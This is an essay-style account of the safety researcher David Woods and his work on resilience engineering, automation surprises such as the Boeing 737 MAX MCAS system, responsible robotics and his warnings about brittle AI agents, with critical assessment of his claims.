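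In *How to design a safety organization*, his chapter in a 2006 book, Woods admits that he partly improvised the design. Congressional staff who had read his analysis asked him how to build a safety office that met his criteria, and the question caught him "completely off guard". He adds a fourth property, informative, and concedes that the four conflict. An office separate from managers can challenge them but soon loses touch with the work, while one involved in every decision may stop challenging anybody. NASA opened a new engineering and safety centre in 2003 but kept it inside the agency, without the separate line to Congress that Woods wanted.

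### Who founded resilience engineering?

In his testimony Woods called resilience engineering a "newly emerging" field. In October 2004, fourteen researchers met at Söderköping in Sweden for the field's first symposium. Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, edited the book that followed, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006). A second symposium that year, in France, drew about eighty people.

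The group studied adaptive capacity, the potential to change how one works when events go beyond what was prepared for. Conventional safety engineering lists hazards and adds a defence against each. Researchers in the new field asked what an organisation would do about a hazard not on the list. They also studied ordinary successful work, because the improvisations that investigators criticise after an accident are often the ones that prevent accidents on other days.

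Woods's biographies give him most of the credit for the field. Adaptive Capacity Labs, a company he co-founded, says he "founded" the field in 2000–2003, and a biography published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, says he "developed" it. *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the software magazine Increment, says he "helped found" it.

The evidence supports the early date. Woods gave a talk on designing for resilience at NASA's Ames Research Center in October 2000, and by September 2003 he was using the field's name in public. The claim that he founded the field alone is weaker. A footnote on the field's background in his own testimony lists Rasmussen, Leveson, the psychologist James Reason and the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe as well as Woods and Cook. Reason had co-written a paper on "institutional resilience" in health care in 2001.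 Dekker's chapter in the 2006 book describes the emergence of a "confused consensus", which suggests that the field had more than one inventor. Woods also credits Hollnagel with a central idea, that resilience is something a system does rather than something it has. Woods repeated this idea in a 2018 essay, also called *Resilience is a Verb*. He may well have been the first to promote the field by name, but a group developed it from older work.

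### A hospital close to its limit

"Resilience" can mean recovering after a shock, or being robust enough to absorb shocks of a known kind. Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018) distinguishes both from graceful extensibility, the ability he cared about most. Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness. It is a system's ability to stretch when events reach or pass the limits of what it can normally handle. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, gives the example of operators who work out on the spot how to change a system so that it runs again after failing in a completely new way.

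Woods published a full theory in 2018. It assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. It treats any person, team or organisation that can adjust its own behaviour as a unit, and each unit can adjust only within a limited range. Events will eventually push a unit towards saturation, when demands use up its capacity to respond. The theory sets out ten short rules, which Woods called "proto-theorems", about how a unit notices that it is running out of capacity, how its neighbours can give it more, and why no unit sees the whole situation.

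Suppose an emergency department has 30 beds, 24 of them occupied at four in the afternoon. Each hour eight patients need a bed and six leave, so the department loses two free beds an hour and will be full at seven. Calling in extra staff and opening an overflow area takes 90 minutes. The nurse in charge therefore has to ask for help by half past five, when three beds are still empty and a manager looking at the figures may see no problem.

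If she waits until seven, three patients will have no bed by the time help arrives at half past eight. It will probably be worse, because staff in a unit near its limit start treating people in corridors, hunting for equipment and losing track of test results. If this cuts departures from six an hour to four, six patients will be without a bed at half past eight. At the 2006 symposium, Robert Wears, an emergency physician, and his colleagues described a real department in this kind of "free fall".

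Woods and Matthieu Branlat had already described three ways in which adaptive systems fail, and the same department can illustrate all three. Waiting until seven is an example of decompensation, or falling behind events. Staff compensate for the growing load so well that it stays hidden until they have no capacity left. Fire commanders guard against this by holding crews in reserve, because help requested only once the need is certain will arrive too late.

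The second failure is working at cross-purposes. A surgical ward upstairs has four empty beds but is keeping them for tomorrow's operations. That is sensible for the ward, but four emergency patients who are ready to move there must stay in the emergency department, which fills two hours sooner than if the ward took them. The department's limit therefore depends partly on the ward, whose staff may not know the department is in trouble.

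The third is sticking to an outdated response. The hospital's plan for a crowded evening is to send ambulances elsewhere, which has worked for years. But during a regional flu epidemic, the other hospitals are also full and are sending ambulances away too. Staff who keep following the plan lose time they could have spent on something else.

A hospital planner could do the bed arithmetic without Woods's theory. The theory adds the advice to monitor spare capacity rather than current performance, and to arrange help from neighbours in advance. It does not specify how many beds or nurses to hold in reserve, and reserves cost money every day they go unused. Woods acknowledged that his rules needed more testing, and researchers studying railways made a first attempt to test them in 2022.

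### Is it vague, or an old idea renamed?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Issues in Safety Science* (2014) that resilience engineering largely repeats the research on high-reliability organisations. That research began at Berkeley in the 1980s, when Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations that had surprisingly few accidents. Weick and Sutcliffe later described these organisations' habits, including preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and deference to expertise.

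Woods's own testimony supports Hopkins's argument, since it presents a "high reliability organization" as the goal for NASA and cites those three habits as what the agency lacked before Columbia. Jean-Christophe Le Coze, a French safety researcher, defended the distinction in *Vive la diversité!*, arguing that the two schools have different roots, one mainly in the study of organisations and the other in cognitive engineering. The Berkeley group's main question was how some organisations keep dangerous work so reliable, while Woods's was what happens when an event falls outside everything they have practised. Hopkins is more convincing about the field as it stood in 2003, but the 2018 theory, with its account of saturation and neighbouring units, is harder to dismiss as a new label.

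Leveson, who co-edited the founding book, has made the harshest complaint about vagueness. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) accused Hollnagel of using undefined terms, giving almost no examples, and attacking a version of safety engineering that she had not met in forty years of practice. She was criticising "Safety-II", Hollnagel's proposal to study what goes right as well as what goes wrong, and she discussed only two of his books, so most of her criticism does not apply directly to Woods. The part that does concerns resilience and adaptability, which she considered worthwhile goals but thought engineers must build into the whole system rather than rely on operators for them. Woods partly agrees. In the abstract for a lecture to control engineers, he wrote that designed systems are more brittle than people realise and that some staff make up the shortfall ad hoc. He too wanted designers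 to build in the ability to stretch.

Measurement remains the field's weakest point. People can easily fall into hindsight bias by calling an organisation resilient because it survived or brittle because it did not. Hollnagel proposed a questionnaire to rate an organisation's potential to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. The ratings depend on respondents' judgement, and a high score does not prove that the organisation will cope with a real surprise. A more promising measure would compare how long help takes to arrive with how long a unit has before it is full. A hospital could record both times, and researchers could check whether the difference predicts trouble.

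### Software outages

Software companies were a better place for Woods and Cook to look for evidence, because their systems fail often and leave detailed records. Woods started a research consortium called SNAFUcatchers, after the military slang for "situation normal, all fouled up". It brought Ohio State researchers together with engineers from IBM, the online marketplace Etsy and the stock exchange IEX.

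The consortium's 2017 STELLA report, named after a snowstorm that struck during its workshop in New York, examined how engineers had dealt with several real failures. The report draws an imaginary line through a software service, with the running programs below it and the engineers above. Nobody can observe the programs directly, so the engineers have to infer what is happening from screens, logs and alerts, much as the crew at Three Mile Island had to infer the position of a valve from a light. Each engineer has a partial and somewhat outdated idea of the system, so handling a failure involves comparing these ideas and correcting them under time pressure.

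The report also introduced the term "dark debt". Programmers already spoke of technical debt, the shortcuts they take knowingly and can fix later. Dark debt is a weakness that arises from how parts of a system interact, and nobody knows it is there until it causes a failure. A company therefore cannot schedule time to remove it and has to depend on people who can respond well when it appears. The report covers only a few outages, and it does not test whether companies that follow its advice have fewer or shorter ones.

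Also in 2017, Woods, Cook and John Allspaw founded Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that helps companies learn from such incidents. Allspaw had been Etsy's chief technology officer.

### Offices, committees and honours

From 1998 to 1999, Woods was president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the main American professional body in his original field. The society also made him a fellow. He was president of the Resilience Engineering Association from 2011 to 2013. At Ohio State he led a university-wide initiative on complexity in natural, social and engineered systems, according to AGCI.

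He continued to advise the government after Columbia. He served on a National Research Council committee whose 2007 report, *Software for Dependable Systems*, urged developers to state exactly what their software must do and produce evidence that it does. He was a member of the FAA and industry group on cockpit automation that issued its final report in 2013. He also sat on two panels on autonomous machines, for the Defense Science Board (2012) and the National Research Council (2014).

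In 1994 Woods shared the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's Ely Award, for the best article in its journal, with Kevin Bennett and a third author, Toms. Their paper was about graphics that combine several readings into one shape, so that a change in how the readings relate is easy to see. *Aviation Week and Space Technology* gave him a Laurels award in 1995 for his research on automated cockpits. He received the society's Kraft Innovator Award in 2002 and a Doolittle fellowship in 2012. In 2018 Philip Smith and Robert Hoffman edited a book in his honour, *Cognitive Systems Engineering: The Future for a Changing World*.

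## What has Woods argued about robots and AI?

Woods first studied AI in the form of expert systems, which gave technicians instructions to carry out. By the 2000s engineers were building robots and software agents that did the work themselves, often alongside people. In 2004 Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, wrote *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* with Woods and three others. They described how people work together well and asked what a machine would need in order to do the same.

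They started from what they called the basic compact. Members of a team agree, usually without saying so, to work towards shared goals and to warn the others when they can no longer do their part. If a surgeon's assistant has to leave the operating table, she says so and checks that somebody has taken over. But an autopilot correcting for ice on the wings may simply disconnect when it reaches its limit, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that is close to stalling.

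Most of the ten challenges follow from this. People need to be able to predict what the machine will do next, see what it is trying to do, and redirect it. The machine has to pick up the same kinds of signals from people and interrupt them only when it is worth the trouble. A good partner also keeps the effort of coordination low. Klein, Woods and their colleagues doubted that any machine they could foresee would be able to take on the compact as fully as a person does.

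The paper sets out aims but gives a designer little to check a product against. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) reviewed 120 articles and produced fourteen rules, which they revised after eight and then thirteen practitioners tried them. One rule is to show data in context. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate can stay below a hospital's alarm threshold for hours, and a nurse who sees the runner's normal rate beside the alarm will know that the threshold is wrong for this patient. The practitioners' comments helped clarify the rules, but they are not evidence that machines built to the rules work better with people.

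### Who answers for a robot?

Woods wrote *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* with Robin Murphy, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University who specialises in rescue robots, which search places such as collapsed buildings. Murphy announced the article in a 2009 post of the same name for CRASAR, her rescue-robotics centre, and reported that the hate mail had already started. She explained in the post that rescue robotics has "humans behind the robot and humans in front of the robot".

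The article proposed replacing the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction in the 1940s. Journalists and some researchers had begun to treat the laws as a serious basis for designing real robots. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods complained that the cultural view of robots had always been "anti-people, pro-robot".

| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
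|---|---|---|
| First law | A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. | People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. |
| Second law | A robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. | A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles. |
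| Third law | A robot must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two laws. | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and in keeping with the first two laws. |

Asimov's first law makes the robot responsible for safety. Murphy and Woods objected that the robots of 2009 could not reliably recognise a human being. A robot is also legally a product, so its maker or owner is liable for the harm it does. Their own first law therefore applies to people. Under it, developers should provide a safety plan, emergency checklists, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and a planned response to foreseeable problems such as a lost radio signal. They criticised research groups that would rather apologise afterwards than get permission first. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon team set out to drive an autonomous car from Pittsburgh to Los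 Angeles without all the permits it needed, and had to stop in Kansas.

The second law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. A hospital robot, for example, might take instructions from a nurse, make way for a visitor and ignore a hacker. The third law requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself and to hand over control smoothly. A robot operated over a slow radio link can't wait for permission to dodge a falling beam, so it must be able to act on its own. When it nears the limit of its abilities, it has to give the operator enough time and information to take over. Murphy and Woods noted the irony that a more autonomous robot needs to be better at coordinating with people.

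They argued that Asimov's second law would fail because computers could not follow open-ended conversation, but language models now do this well. Their point about responsibility does not depend on this, because a company still chooses to build and sell the robot, however well the robot understands language.

*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), a notice in IEEE Intelligent Systems, which had published the article, summarised the objection that the new laws, like Asimov's, assume a robot can make moral decisions. The objection has some force against the second law, because someone has to judge which response is appropriate. Suppose an ambulance driver without a pass orders a security robot to open a gate. The best reply is that designers make most of these judgements in advance, when they decide whom the robot will obey, and the first law holds them accountable for that choice. If they did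 not foresee the ambulance, the robot can call a guard to decide. This reply fails when there is no guard to call, which may well happen if a company wants to save on staff.

### Wrong, strong and silent

Dekker and Woods's *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) concerns machines that have no such handover. "Strong" automation has the authority to act without human approval, and "silent" automation gives people little idea of what it is doing. Such automation goes wrong when its model of the world does not match its actual situation. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 about these "literal-minded" machines, whose actions would be correct if their model of the world were correct.

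The paper's main case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down if it rose too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wing met the air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It could push for ten seconds, stop, and start again five seconds later, for as long as the false reading lasted. Dekker and Woods calculate that it had twice the strength of the pilots' inputs.

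The pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals and training. An alert that was meant to warn crews when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing knew this before the crash but had not told the regulator.

Afterwards Boeing told pilots to deal with the problem by switching off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and turning the stabiliser with a hand wheel. An Ethiopian Airlines crew switched the motor off in March 2019, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, which also let MCAS push the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

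Dekker and Woods argue that the system that failed included the sensor, the missing alert, the manual and the means of switching MCAS off, as well as the software. They disagree with the many people who said after the accidents that the automation had not failed, since the software did what its designers had specified.

One could reasonably object that this was bad engineering at one company rather than a general danger. Boeing's repair was fairly ordinary, since MCAS now compares both sensors and no longer keeps pushing the nose down repeatedly. Dekker and Woods accept that standard methods could have fixed the sensor problem, but they argue that the next accident comes as a surprise because each one is treated as a separate design fault.

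A 2025 re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, led by Michael Rayo of Ohio State, gives these claims some support. Woods summarises it in his 2025 slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. In some cases, one automated system hid a fault in another. In others, it compensated for the fault until the aircraft was in such an unusual state that the crew could hardly recover. Eighteen selected cases cannot show how common such failures are, but they make it difficult to attribute all of them to Boeing.

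Woods's favourite example outside aviation is Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose software began making unintended trades in 2012. In *Outmaneuver Complexity*, an episode of the podcast No Way Out, he said the software staff could not find the cause and their usual remedies did not work. They had to persuade the firm's leaders to stop trading, which was about the most drastic step the firm could take. By the time the leaders decided, the firm had lost nearly half a billion dollars.

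### Nurses with an AI adviser

MCAS acted by itself, but many AI systems only advise people. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Dane Morey, Rayo and Woods tested whether trained people catch such systems' mistakes. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten patients' records and rate how worried they were that each patient would soon need emergency care. Sometimes participants saw only the patient's data, and sometimes they also saw an AI prediction, AI notes marking the data that mattered, or both.

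Participants did at least 50% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and roughly 100% worse when its predictions were most misleading. The evidence that contradicted the AI was on their screens. In his 2025 slides, Woods concluded from research on such aids that they help or harm depending on the difficulty of the problem, and that explanations from the AI did not improve the joint result.

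Nearly all the participants were students working from records, and the researchers deliberately included cases that the AI got wrong, so the study cannot be used to estimate how many patients such a tool would harm on a real ward. It does show why average performance is a poor basis for approving such a tool. A tool could improve a hospital's overall results by helping with most patients while badly misleading staff about a few, who might be the ones who most need a nurse to notice something odd.

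### The second gold rush

In his 2024 interview with Willis, Woods called the present AI boom the second "gold rush", after the one he had watched in Pittsburgh in the 1980s. When Willis brought up AI "winters", Woods said that the first boom had produced lasting change, though not the change its promoters expected. Of the AI start-ups he remembered, only one was still active a few years later, and by then it was selling advanced software engineering rather than AI. He also recalled the phrase "irrational exuberance", which Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, used in 1996 during the dot-com boom. Woods said that such a period is both a bubble and an advance.

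Woods expects real gains from the technology but only temporary relief for the people using it, because leaders seldom use a new tool to lighten their staff's workload. Instead, they ask for more work, done faster and in more complicated ways, which brings everyone back near their limits. This appears as the "Law of Stretched Systems" in Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, the notes to a 2025 interview.

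Woods first saw brittleness in the expert systems of the 1980s. He told Willis that it is universal and that the next increase in computing power will not eliminate it. In his view, better machines still have limits, but in different places, so problems appear somewhere new. He called this "a formal as well as empirical result", citing both theorems and field studies.

### Which part is proved?

The empirical half rests on cases that Woods and others have collected, in which a diagnostic program misled technicians, autopilots surprised pilots, and emergency departments ran out of beds. Their strength is that they cover very different kinds of work. But researchers usually looked for cases where something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot establish that every system is brittle.

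For the formal half, Woods (2019) cites the idea that systems are "robust yet fragile", which he takes from a 2000 paper by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle. They studied a designer who has a fixed amount of some resource and a list of possible events with known probabilities. The designer divides the resource among the events to minimise the expected loss, Σ*pᵢLᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of event *i* and *Lᵢ* is the loss it causes. *Lᵢ* falls as the event's share of the resource, *rᵢ*, increases, and the total, Σ*rᵢ*, cannot exceed the amount available.

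Suppose a city has 11 units of protection to divide between floods, which make up 99% of its emergencies, and earthquakes, which make up 1%. Each emergency does damage equal to 100 divided by the units assigned to that type. Average damage is lowest with almost exactly 10 units for floods and 1 for earthquakes. A flood then does damage of 10 and an earthquake 100, for an average of 10.9, compared with 18.2 under an even split. If earthquakes come to make up half of all emergencies, the average rises to 55 under the optimised split but stays at 18.2 under an even one.

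This result illustrates Woods's point that tuning a system for expected events can leave it exposed to others. But it assumes that the budget is fixed, the designer trusts the old probabilities, and nobody moves any units after the first earthquakes. Doubling the budget would halve the damage in both situations, to about 5.5 and 27.5, even though the units would still be badly split. That does not fit easily with the 2025 slides, where Woods wrote that messiness is "conserved" when people try to improve systems.

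Control engineers do have a true conservation law, which Doyle's group has used in related work. Let *S*(ω) be the factor by which a feedback controller shrinks or magnifies a disturbance of frequency ω. For a broad class of stable systems, ∫ ln|*S*(ω)| dω = 0 over all frequencies, so a controller that suppresses slow disturbances must magnify some faster ones. The standard form applies to linear systems whose rules do not change with time, which excludes language models and hospitals.

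The slides also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Real problems are a small and highly patterned subset, so one method can still be better at nearly all the problems people care about.

Alderson and Doyle (2010) put the general idea more carefully in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*. They argued that engineers and evolution add complexity mainly to make systems robust, and that the added complexity can itself make systems fragile. Woods has good grounds for saying that a finite machine in a changing world will meet events it cannot handle. But no theorem he cites proves that every AI system will be brittle, meaning that it will fail *sharply* when it meets such events, so he needs the field studies to support that claim.

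### How could one test current models for brittleness?

An ordinary accuracy score is a poor test of Woods's claim. A model might answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% when it must get five close variants of each question right in a row.

Chance alone could explain the whole drop, although it resembles brittleness because a small change to an easy question can produce a wrong answer. A model with a 3% risk of a slip on each try, on every question, would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time. Such a model would be slightly unreliable everywhere rather than brittle, because a brittle system performs well up to some limit and then much worse.

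Wrong answers would be better evidence of a limit if they clustered in one kind of question, such as those about pictures, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. That would fit Woods's view that more computing does not remove every weakness. But easy questions are still the wrong place to look, because Woods says brittleness appears when an event falls outside a system's model, which is different from how often the system makes mistakes. A direct test would make a task stranger in small steps and record whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. Researchers would also have to say beforehand where they expected the limit to be. Otherwise they could place it to fit any result, and nothing could count against the theory.

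### Warnings from 2025

Woods became blunter in 2025. On No Way Out, he joked that the new gold rush was so much more powerful because it had added one letter, turning AI into AGI (artificial general intelligence). He called predictions that AI will ruin humanity or bring endless abundance "childish stories", because nobody can foresee how such an unstable period will turn out. That uncertainty is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of either kind, but it does not show that the dangers are small, and the bad outcomes still have to be taken seriously.

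He also said that machines "don't reframe", meaning that they keep working within their model when the world no longer fits it. As a blanket claim, this is out of date, because current AI agents will drop an approach when a test fails and try another. His worry applies better to cases like MCAS, where every check the machine can make looks normal because its input is false.

His argument about "slop", the mass of unreliable material that AI produces, draws more directly on his own research. He had studied control-room operators who knew that some of their instruments were faulty but not which ones. They came to doubt the good instruments as well and found it hard to act decisively. People in that position tend to go back to the most basic data they can trust and build a new explanation from there. Woods fears that AI-generated material will leave them without any data they can trust.

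According to the notes from Counter-Errorism, which the hosts made with AI tools, he also warned that executives would use cheap, subsidised chatbots to justify cutting staff. Once companies depended on the chatbots, suppliers would charge the full price. Competition between suppliers could prove that forecast wrong. Losing the staff would be harder to reverse because, by Woods's account, they quietly fix what the machines get wrong.

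In December 2025 Woods told a seminar in Norway that the rush to deploy AI agents was heading towards "safety and systems engineering malpractice". He wants developers to test how well people and software agents coordinate after something disrupts their work, rather than testing the software alone. He and his colleagues have also built a "What's Next" diagram, which shows what each part of an automated system is about to do. He said on No Way Out that they had wanted to put such a display in cockpits decades earlier, but Boeing would not help unless an airline asked for it.
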